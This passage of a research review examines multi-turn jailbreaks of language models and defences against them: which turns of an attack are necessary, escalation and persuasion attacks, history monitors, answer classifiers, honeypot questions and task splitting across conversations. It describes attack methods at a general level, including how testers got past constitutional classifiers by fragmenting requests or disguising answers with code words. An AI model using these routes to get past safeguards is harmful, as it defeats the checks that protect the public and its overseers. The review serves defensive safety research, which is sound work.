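Deleting any one of the three exchanges leaves the attack working, but for different reasons. C does nothing, while A and B can each stand in for the other. A and B are *jointly necessary*, meaning that the attack survives the loss of either one but fails without both. In an attack tree, an AND node joins the request to an OR node with A and B under it. The 52.9% figure includes both idle exchanges like C and substitutes like A and B. A defender can ignore C, but has to cover both A and B to gain anything from either.

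*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If two agents do identical work, removing either one changes nothing, so a score based on single removals gives both zero. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. In the example, with the request always present, A and B each get one half and C gets zero.

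Many attacks appear to have no single necessary turn. *Not All Turns Matter* later collected 4,464 successful attacks to train a defence, and the deletion test found 2,528 necessary exchanges in them. Even if each was in a different conversation, 1,936 conversations (43%) contained none. Some of those will have succeeded on the first message, so there was no earlier exchange to delete.

Subramanian and colleagues looked for decisive passages in 1,217 unsafe conversations by replacing candidate pieces of the user's messages with neutral text. In 579 of them (48%), no single replacement lowered the harmfulness score enough to count. Other passages may have had the same effect as the one replaced, or some conversations may have been wrongly labelled unsafe. In the subset that two people checked, both confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84.2% of the conversations with a strongly decisive passage,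 but in only 41.9% of those without one.

They also deleted several passages at once. A model they had trained selected the most suspicious 15% of the user's words from anywhere in the conversation. Deleting those words made the final answer safe in 84.3% of the conversations that were still unsafe when replayed unchanged, more than deleting the same number of words at random. This result would be expected if, when one passage is removed, the others can still lead to an unsafe answer. But the deleted words could include the final request, so the figure doesn't show how much the earlier turns contributed.

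### Position and target model

The percentages in *Not All Turns Matter* combine all positions in the conversation, so they don't show whether early exchanges were necessary more often than later ones. The paper's evidence on position comes from a separate comparison of successful and failed conversations, in which a safety classifier labelled each of the attacker's messages safe, controversial or unsafe.

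Successful attacks mostly opened with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed attacks tended either to become explicit too early or to be still harmless, or harmless again, near the end. The researchers conclude that a message's effect depends on the stage at which it arrives.

That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because nobody moved the same message from one position to another. The late messages may even be harmless because the attack was failing. The attacker reads the model's replies, and the researchers note that refusals and safety warnings can pull it off course. The systematization's experiments on question order are better evidence, since they rearranged the questions deliberately.

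Successful attacks also differed between target models. The opening message was safe in 78% of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, 87% on gpt-oss-20b (an open model that OpenAI released in 2025) and 56% on Llama 3.1-8B. By the fifth turn, 80% of the messages to Qwen were unsafe, compared with fewer than half of those to the other two.

The models differed most in what happened after an early refusal (one in the first two turns of a five-turn conversation). Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover, while those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Part of this difference may reflect which requests draw early refusals, as with the early refusals that Singhania and colleagues counted. If the difference is real, an early refusal only delays most attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, but it stops most attacks on gpt-oss-20b until the attacker starts a new conversation.

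In ordinary tasks, a reply's position is a poor guide to whether it matters. Li and colleagues found that 57.6% of their replacements changed nothing, 31.5% improved the final result and 10.8% made it worse. The effect of a replacement had almost no correlation with its distance from the final message (−0.005) and only a weak one with its relative position (−0.139). They chose conversations that had gone badly, so the share of improvements is probably higher than it would be in other conversations.

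### Training a defence on the necessary turns

If some early exchanges are necessary, a model could learn to answer them more carefully. *Not All Turns Matter* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using its 4,464 successful attacks. Of the 2,528 necessary exchanges, 2,248 had a reply that looked harmless by itself and wasn't a refusal. A filter that reads one reply at a time would be unlikely to stop these.

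They had a language model rewrite those replies to stay helpful but reveal less and limit the acceptable uses. It replaced the harmful replies in 4,777 turns, including the last turn of every attack, with refusals or safe alternatives. They then trained the model to prefer the rewritten replies to the originals. They trained a second version only on the harmful turns, so comparing the two shows what the earlier, harmless-looking turns added.

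The table gives attack success rates against each version. MUSE-A is a published attack, like ActorAttack, and SafeMT and MUSE-D are earlier training methods.

| Safety training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | The study's own attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 62.2% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 13.6% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 29.3% |
| Harmful turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
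| Harmful turns and earlier necessary ones | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% |

(The paper prints an average of 58.6% for the first row, but its three figures average 62.2%.)

The training worked well, but almost all the benefit came from the harmful turns. Adding the earlier turns lowered the average attack success rate only from 9.6% to 9.0%. If each attack ran on 159 goals, as the percentages imply, successes fell from 46 to 43 out of 477, which could easily be chance. The researchers say the earlier turns let the model intervene sooner, but these results barely support that claim.

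The choice of attack also affects the comparison between methods. SafeMT's training data came from ActorAttack conversations, and SafeMT did best against ActorAttack. The new defence likewise learned from the kind of attack that produced the third column, but its gains also extended to single-message jailbreaks. Their success rate fell from 32.3% to 8.3% on one collection and from 36.4% to 7.7% on another.

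The model stayed about as capable as before. Its accuracy went from 73.3% to 73.5% on MMLU (a broad exam), from 86.5% to 84.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 34.2% to 35.6% on GPQA (difficult science questions). The version trained only on harmful turns scored 73.5%, 83.5% and 32.0%. The researchers also say that their method avoids unnecessary refusals, but exam questions are a poor test of that, because even an overcautious model would answer most of them. A proper test would need harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which a model trained to be wary of early turns is most likely to refuse.

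### Does the opening turn settle the outcome?

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion about position, that the break is "largely set in the opening turn". Their attacker is a small language model with a list of 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology. At each of up to five turns, it assesses the target's last reply, chooses a technique and writes a message. They tested it on four open models from 2024 with 543 harmful requests, and counted an answer as a success if the HarmBench classifier scored it above 0.9.

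The first three columns below are their cumulative success rates. The fourth combines their final results on the three sets of requests. The last, calculated from the first two, gives the second turn's success rate on the requests where the first turn had failed.

| Model | Turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | By turn 5 | Turn 2, among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 34% |
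| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 67% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 76% |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the successful attacks succeeded on the first message, so they were effectively single-message jailbreaks. They show that a good opening message is often enough on these models, but not that the opening determines how a longer conversation ends.

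The last column contradicts the second claim for Mistral and Qwen. On Mistral, the second message succeeded with three-quarters of the requests for which the first had failed, a higher rate than the first message achieved on all requests. On Qwen, the two rates were about the same. On these models, a failed first message was therefore weak evidence that the next would fail. On Llama and Gemma, the third message succeeded with only 6% or 7% of the remaining requests, so the outcome was mostly clear after two turns, perhaps because only the hardest requests were left.

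The early successes are also partly due to how Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker. They divided the reward for success by the turn number, so succeeding on the fifth turn earned a fifth as much as succeeding on the first. When they removed this division in a test on Qwen, successes came later, and the average success rate fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. The timing therefore depends on what the attacker is rewarded for, as well as on where the model is weak.

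To show that the opening causes the outcome, an experimenter would have to vary the opening and hold the rest of the conversation constant. Feng and colleagues let the attacker choose its techniques, and they describe the success rates for each technique as observational. Techniques used later in a conversation are applied to harder requests, and the attacker may choose different techniques for different subjects. Feng and colleagues propose assigning the technique at random at matched points in a conversation, which would remove both problems.

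*ADVERSA* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a tiny scale, with three of its four successful jailbreaks in the first round. The researchers interpret this more cautiously, pointing out that if the opening is enough, the experiment never tests sustained pressure.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to the needed experiment because it varies the pressure on an AI agent in the first turn and measures whether the agent keeps to a rule in the second. In one setting, a DeepSeek model resisted a manager's order in the second turn 25% of the time after a first turn without pressure, and 95% of the time after it had resisted a manager's spoken request in the first. The 95% figure counts only runs in which the agent resisted at first, which may select cases where it was firmer anyway, and workplace rules differ considerably from jailbreaks. Still, the result suggests that an early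 refusal can strengthen later ones, as it did for some of the models in Jordan's experiment.

### Removing several turns at once

Wei and colleagues removed turns in blocks from successful attacks of up to five turns. They sent only the last message in a new conversation, then only the last two, and so on, with the target model writing new replies each time. They looked for the fewest final messages that reached about the same harmfulness score as the original attack.

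In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the shortest run of messages that still succeeded averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages. Among two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one attack method and 64% for another, as calculated from the average lengths.

The model writes new replies, so the later turns keep no trace of the deleted ones. This fixes one of the problems with deleting a single exchange. But the method gives a five-turn attack up to five chances to succeed and keeps the shortest success, so a replay that succeeds by chance makes the attack look more compressible than it is. The method also removes turns only from the start, so in the example with A, B and C, it would keep everything from B onwards and count the small talk in C as necessary.

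The result suggests that relying on early turns is risky for defenders. Wei and colleagues stress that an attacker may need the opening messages to discover which later ones work, but the attacker can often leave them out the next time. A monitor that recognises only the opening of a known attack would miss the shortened version. Blocking early turns could still slow down an attacker who has no working conversation yet, but none of these deletion experiments measures that effect.

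The middle of a conversation is harder to assess, because Wei and colleagues never removed a middle turn while keeping an earlier one, and the single-exchange results aren't separated by position. Both designs keep the attacker's last message on the assumption that it is necessary, which is reasonable where it contains the prohibited request. The only direct comparison between acting late and acting both early and late comes from the defence trained on necessary turns, where adding the early turns made almost no difference.

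A fuller test would delete every combination of earlier exchanges. Four earlier exchanges give 16 versions of the conversation, including the unchanged one, and the model should answer each version several times. Its repeated answers to the unchanged version would show how much the results vary by chance. Comparing the versions would distinguish exchanges that have no effect from those that can replace each other, and would show the smallest set that a defender has to block. In the example, that set is A and B together, so a defence that blocked only A would not stop the attack.

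## Trials of defences within one conversation

The deletion experiments started from conversations whose outcome was already known. A deployed defence has to work during the conversation, and the user nearly always means no harm. Such a defence can act in four places, which cover different parts of the attack tree.

| Where the defence acts | What it covers in the tree | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
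| The incoming message | Any single step whose wording gives it away | Before the model replies |
| The accumulated history | The escalation route as a whole, and task splitting within one conversation | Before the model replies, once a pattern has appeared |
| The outgoing answer | The prohibited reply, where direct requests and escalation both end | While the model writes |
| The model's own knowledge | The ability to produce the content, which every route needs | Before release |

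Researchers have tested these defences on different models, with different attacks and judges, so the reported success rates are hard to compare. False alarms limit every detection-based defence, and their effect is calculated the same way for each.

### A hundred attacks in a million conversations

Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations are hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. An operator who refused every flagged conversation would turn away about 105 innocent users for each attack stopped. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only five more attacks, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 innocent users.

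This calculation assumes one verdict per conversation, but the detector has to run at every turn because an attack could finish at any of them. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector flags 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of harmless ten-turn conversations, or nearly 96,000 in the million. Keeping the rate per conversation at 1% would require a rate of about 0.1% per turn. Real errors cluster, since a chat about poisons for a crime novel may trigger the detector repeatedly while one about gardening may never trigger it. The true figure is therefore between 1% and 9.6%.

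Early blocking suffers most from false alarms, because the opening turns of an escalating attack are usually not recognisable as an attack. Each turn at which a defence can refuse adds false alarms, but it adds detections only if attacks are recognisable at that turn.

### Checking the user's messages

A filter on incoming messages can stop a direct request. It can also stop the last step of an escalation if the attacker words that step bluntly. The filter acts before the model writes anything, which is especially useful when the model controls other software and its reply could trigger an irreversible action.

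*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, still works in a conversation. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening ("Sure") and calculates the gradient, which describes how changes to the target model's parameters would affect the likelihood of that opening. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores each message by the cosine similarity (how closely two directions agree) between its gradient and the average gradient of known unsafe requests. This takes one backward pass through the model per message and requires access to the model's parameters.

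GradSafe scored windows of one or more consecutive user messages, and each conversation's score was that of its highest-scoring window. The attacks were 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. The comparison set consisted of 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written on subjects such as cooking and travel, and 2,000 real ones, matched to the attacks for length, from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

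The main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With three-message windows on Llama 3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones from WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not all of those flags were wrong, but a detector that flags so many conversations is unusable.

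On real conversations, the detector did best when it read one message at a time, with an AUC of 0.81. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks. In the hypothetical million conversations, 100 of them attacks, it would catch 51 attacks and raise 99,990 false alarms, nearly 2,000 for each attack caught.

The detector's AUC fell to 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, in which harmless text pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction. That explanation doesn't fit the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where scoring everything together worked best, although no setting did much better than guessing (0.55 to 0.59).

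The result on Crescendo is more damaging. Sheta and colleagues scored 149 successful escalations and found an AUC of 0.50 with single messages, which is no better than chance. With three-message windows the AUC fell to 0.31, meaning the detector usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats. The attacker's messages were formal and neutral, so a filter that reads only the user's side has almost nothing to detect in this kind of attack. The harmful content typically appeared in the model's reply. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, did even worse on the same user messages (0.14 to 0.19), though it is meant to read replies as well.

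### Reading the whole conversation

A monitor that reads the conversation history can block a request because of earlier messages. It can therefore treat an escalation as one attack rather than as unrelated messages, and detect a task split across several requests if they are all in the same chat.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, adapt a method from control theory for keeping a machine within a set of safe states. Their filter converts each user message into a list of numbers, uₖ, and updates a running summary of the conversation, xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ). A small network calculates h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus that of the most likely safe rating. The filter blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a safety margin that the operator chooses.

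The filter takes little compute to run, with 115 million parameters including the part that converts text into numbers, but it tends to act late. In an example from Hu and colleagues, h stays below zero through five messages about a film genre and becomes positive only at the sixth, which asks for the prohibited plan.

On GPT-4o, the filter with a margin (η) of 0.001 lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 60.0% to 3.5% and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26.0%. Refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose only from 0.4% to 2.6%. On Llama-3-8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 lowered Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%, but the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 64.5% to 46.7%. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter removed general-knowledge questions that came without any context. If a blocked question counts as wrong, the stricter filter blocked more than a quarter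 of the questions the model would otherwise have got right. Refusals on XSTest hardly changed (8.7% and 9.6%), so a standard test for unnecessary refusals missed most of the false alarms.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) retested this filter alongside its own defence. Like *Not All Turns Matter*, it trained a model on whole conversations, but the TRACE model also writes a short analysis before each reply. It lists signs of manipulation, scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation from 1 to 10, and rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. That rating determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses. Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B to do this using 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

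The table shows attack success rates for six of the seven attacks tested, and its last row shows the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fully. The ICON attack places the request in a context that looks authoritative.

| | No defence | Hu and colleagues' filter | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
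| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| *Harmless prompts answered fully* | 93.0% | 87.5% | 93.3% |

The filter worked well against two of these attacks but had little effect on three others. Crescendo still succeeded with 60% of goals, even though Hu and colleagues had included Crescendo conversations in their training data. An attacker free to choose would pick one of the attacks that the filter misses, as the attack tree predicts. TRACE performed more evenly across the attacks and also worked against FITD, which was not in its training data.

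TRACE also acts mainly late in the conversation. It noted signs of manipulation at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and refused at 76% of seventh turns. The attacks that last seven turns aren't a random sample, since many others will have ended sooner, but the first turn clearly gave the model very little evidence of manipulation.

The false-alarm results are encouraging but incomplete. The sensitive prompts in the last row of the table were single messages, and the harmless conversations in which TRACE found almost no signs of manipulation were about ordinary subjects. A long, innocent conversation that gradually approaches a sensitive subject would be a harder test. The analysis also uses about 250 extra tokens (word fragments) for each harmless turn and about 520 for each turn under attack.

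Miah and colleagues also calculate the attacker's effort per success by dividing the average effort per goal by the success rate, much like the c/p that an analyst can write on a leaf. TRACE increased this effort by a factor of 3 to 122, depending on the attack. The factor of 122 is for ICON and is based on only two successes in 120 goals, so a third success would have reduced it to about 80.

An attacker who restarts the conversation removes the history that such a monitor relies on. Against an automated attack that sends single messages, TRACE lowered the success rate within three attempts from 67.5% to 11.7%, but the attacker still succeeded on 38.3% of goals when given ten attempts.

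### Questions that reveal intent

A defence can try to produce evidence of a user's intent rather than wait for it. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) borrows this idea from network security, where a honeypot is a decoy that attracts intruders. A second language model adds a follow-up question to the main reply that appears to invite the user further into the subject but contains nothing usable. A user who keeps pursuing these questions reveals what they are after. A separate filter rewrites any dangerous detail in the main reply.

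Such a question could make the flags more accurate. Suppose the operator puts it to the 95 attackers and 9,999 innocent users flagged earlier, and 80% of the attackers but 2% of the innocent users take the bait. That would leave 76 attackers and about 200 innocent users, raising the share of correct flags from about 1% to 28%.

It is not known whether real users behave like this. Wu and colleagues report that their system stopped 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o alone, but their test set contained no harmless inputs, so a system that refused every message would have scored 100%. *HoneyTrap* (2026), a similar defence, shows its suspicion score rising over a three-turn example, which doesn't settle the question either. The method also has drawbacks that these tests don't measure. Innocent users receive vaguer answers and leading questions, and a careful attacker can learn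 to ignore the bait.

### Checking the answer in context

A direct request or an escalation succeeds only if the model gives a prohibited reply, so a check on the reply can catch the attack even when the attacker's messages seem innocent.

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. The classifiers assess the user's input and the model's output separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

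*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that attackers got past constitutional classifiers. In the first, they scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless text and had the model reassemble it. In the second, they had the model disguise its answer, for example with innocent code words, so that it looked harmless unless read alongside the question. Under two attacks of the second kind, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so disguised answers are likely to be worse.

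Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation, and can stop the answer partway. They tested four systems by having people search for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

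| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

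The system with the internal probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but this could be luck. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts, where between three and four would be expected at the rate of the separate classifiers. The evidence for reading answers in context is stronger when the three systems that do so are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. However, the target models and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests. Outside the main programme, expert testers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks against the system with a small and a larger classifier. Universal jailbreaks work on most questions in a field.

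Anthropic presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop did not come from the new design, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries. Even so, a 0.05% rate would affect only 0.5% of conversations with ten independent queries, compared with 9.6% for a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. Some of the refusals Anthropic counted will have been correct, because the 0.05% covers all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, including hostile queries.

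An answer check can run at every turn without flagging many harmless conversations, because they rarely contain what it is looking for. A history monitor has to judge where a conversation is heading, and many innocent conversations move towards sensitive subjects without reaching anything prohibited. But these classifiers cover only a narrow field, and an operator who also wanted to cover fraud, harassment and hacking would meet many more borderline answers. The testers could also use any tactic, so the results don't measure protection against escalation in particular.

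### A cheap check followed by a closer one

The last two systems in the table use little compute because they check exchanges in two stages. In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already calculates while writing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores.

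In production, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. The classifier therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flagged. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced over a hundred times as many refusals.

The same approach would reduce false alarms in the invented example of a million conversations. Suppose a first check flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations, and a closer check then still flags 97% of those attacks and 1% of those harmless conversations. Together they catch 95 attacks, as before, but the number of harmless conversations flagged falls from 9,999 to 500. If the closer check uses 20 times as much compute as the first, the average compute per conversation is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, compared with 20 for using the closer check on everything.

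These savings depend on the closer check making different mistakes from the first one. If both wrongly flag the same crime novelist, the closer check adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

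Two-stage checking can also miss attacks, since an attack that gets past the lighter first check never reaches the closer second one. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) instead runs three checks before the model replies and one on the finished answer, and any of them can block. This gives the defender four chances to catch an attack, but if each check had an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, together they would flag 3.9% of harmless turns.

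Training the probe raised a small-scale version of the early-detection problem. Two answers can share the same harmless opening sentences even though only one later becomes harmful. If each label describes the whole exchange, ordinary training pushes the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, which lets it treat the shared opening as harmless.

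The opening of an escalation raises the same difficulty over several turns, because most users who write such messages are innocent and refusing them would be a mistake. A closer check of the conversation takes only some computing, so a defender can use a suspicious opening to trigger one without refusing on that evidence alone. This keeps part of what Hutchins and colleagues wanted from early detection.

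### Where partial answers escape

Under the attack-tree approach, defences should target the step that different attacks share. Within one conversation, the prohibited reply comes closest to being that step. Attackers can often change or drop the messages that lead up to it, but even the Crescendo attacks in which the user's messages looked harmless had to elicit harmful replies to succeed.

If an attacker can collect an answer over several replies, getting one complete reply is no longer a step that all attacks share. Suppose a useful answer needs ten details, and a classifier blocks any reply that contains five or more. Three replies with four, three and three details would all pass, giving the attacker all ten. Access to the earlier conversation helps only if the classifier bases its decision on the total number of details.

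*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that looks for the earliest turn at which sending the proposed reply would make everything disclosed so far sufficient for a harmful action. The researchers trained and tested it on attack conversations with that turn labelled, and on similar but harmless conversations. They report substantially better detection than earlier monitors, with few unnecessary refusals. That turn is a better target than the harmfulness of each reply by itself, and it gives the defender a reason to wait before blocking. But the attacker keeps the replies sent before the block, as with any task split across turns.

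Part of an answer can also get out before the classifier reacts. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point while the model is writing, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate. An attack that obtained 40% of the usual detail on all eight questions wouldn't count as a high-risk vulnerability either. The operator could hold back each answer until the check finishes, but users would wait longer.

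*THRD* (2026) allows more leakage because it evaluates each reply only after the user has received it, then uses the result to decide how to handle the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply rarely gives an attacker enough to cause harm. That is plausible for a slow escalation, but the check comes too late if a single reply contains everything the attacker wanted.

An attacker who collects the parts in separate conversations escapes all of these checks.

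### Removing knowledge from the model

Every route in the tree, including task splitting, needs a model that can produce the content. If a developer leaves the relevant material out of the training data, attackers can extract less, however many times they restart. This defence raises no false alarms during a conversation and requires no extra computation per message. It also stays in place when a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), whereas anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the classifiers.

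Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Tests of its predecessor, Kimi K3, had shown why it might be needed. American and British government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

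Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says the company was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, but notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out.

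Hacking ability is probably hard to remove cleanly, because it draws heavily on general programming skill. Much of the skill a model uses to find and fix software faults also helps it exploit them, so removing that skill would make the model worse at the work most customers want it for. Knowledge with few legitimate uses should be easier to remove without harming other abilities. Attackers can also supply missing material in the conversation, or train it back into a model whose weights are public. Moonshot chose the step that all the routes share, but outsiders would need to run tests to establish how much harder that step has become.

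## Trials of defences when a task is split between conversations

The classifiers and history monitors in the previous trials all work within one conversation, so an attacker can try to avoid them by using several. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about battery chemistry in one chat, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third, then builds a robot from the answers. An attacker can split a prohibited goal into separate questions in the same way.

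Splitting a task between conversations fits an AND node better than any other attack in the tree. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time can correctly classify each one as harmless and still miss the attack, because it has no information about which conversations belong together or who will combine the answers.

In principle, the AND node favours the defender, who has to withhold only one part. In practice, innocent people ask for the same parts.

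### Why filtering each answer is not enough

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general argument. It treats a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set P and replaces everything else. It writes a prohibited text as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where the e's are simpler pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The provider has to permit the pieces at some level of detail, down to single letters if necessary, or the model would be useless. The attacker can request each piece in a separate conversation, where the filter has no access to the other pieces or to S. The filter can therefore guarantee that every answer is in P, but not that their combination is.

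In theory, an attacker could extract a prohibited text from a model with only two permitted replies, by treating one as 0 and the other as 1 and obtaining the text digit by digit. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, where several robots together poison someone by each performing an innocent-looking task.

Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack is often impractical. The attacker has to know S and which pieces to ask for, and anyone who can put the letters of a text in the right order already has the text. So the argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how much a real attacker gains. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem and managing it with access controls and user monitoring.

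### Measuring what harmless answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure of the attacker's gain. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a prohibited question before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Suppose someone wants to find out which of four equally likely restaurants will host their surprise party, so p₀ = 0.25. One friend lets slip that the restaurant is by the river, which leaves two, so p₁ = 0.5 and the leakage is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. Another friend mentions that it serves fish. On its own, this remark would also have left two restaurants and leaked 0.5. But only one restaurant is by the river and serves fish, so together the remarks leak 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. A rule that allowed each friend to leak up to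 0.5 would have permitted both remarks, and the person would have learned where the party was.

Multiplying by p₁ makes the measure reflect how much the attacker knows at the end. Rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% have the same ratio, but only the second leaves the attacker fairly confident, and its leakage is 100 times as large.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small model attacked a larger one protected by the same filter, either by splitting each question or with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a single request. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on average in biology and PAIR leaked 0.43. In chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With a Llama model as the attacker, splitting clearly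 leaked more in both subjects. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, with 0.34 flags per biology attack when Mistral-7B was the attacker, compared with 1.15 for PAIR, over about six exchanges.

A provider could try to cap how much each answer leaks. If each answer leaks at most ε, whatever the attacker already believes, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between them. The provider could enforce the cap by giving the real answer only with probability ε/L, where L is the most that any answer could leak, and otherwise returning nothing. With a total limit of 1 over ten questions and L = 1, ε is 0.1, so the model would answer one question in ten on average, and innocent users would also lose nine-tenths of the benefit. It is also hard to see how anyone would calculate L for an open-ended chat service.

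### How much splitting helps an attacker

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reported an early experiment in which the attacker didn't need the well-guarded model to do anything wrong. The task was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote a program without the flaw, and a weaker open model then added it. GPT-4 judged the results. With Llama 2 70B as the weaker model, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone, even when it performed both steps. This was the largest gain among the pairs, and some open models already succeeded about a quarter of the time without help. The models are now old, but this way of splitting the task still matters for defence because the only malicious step used a model that the attacker could run privately.

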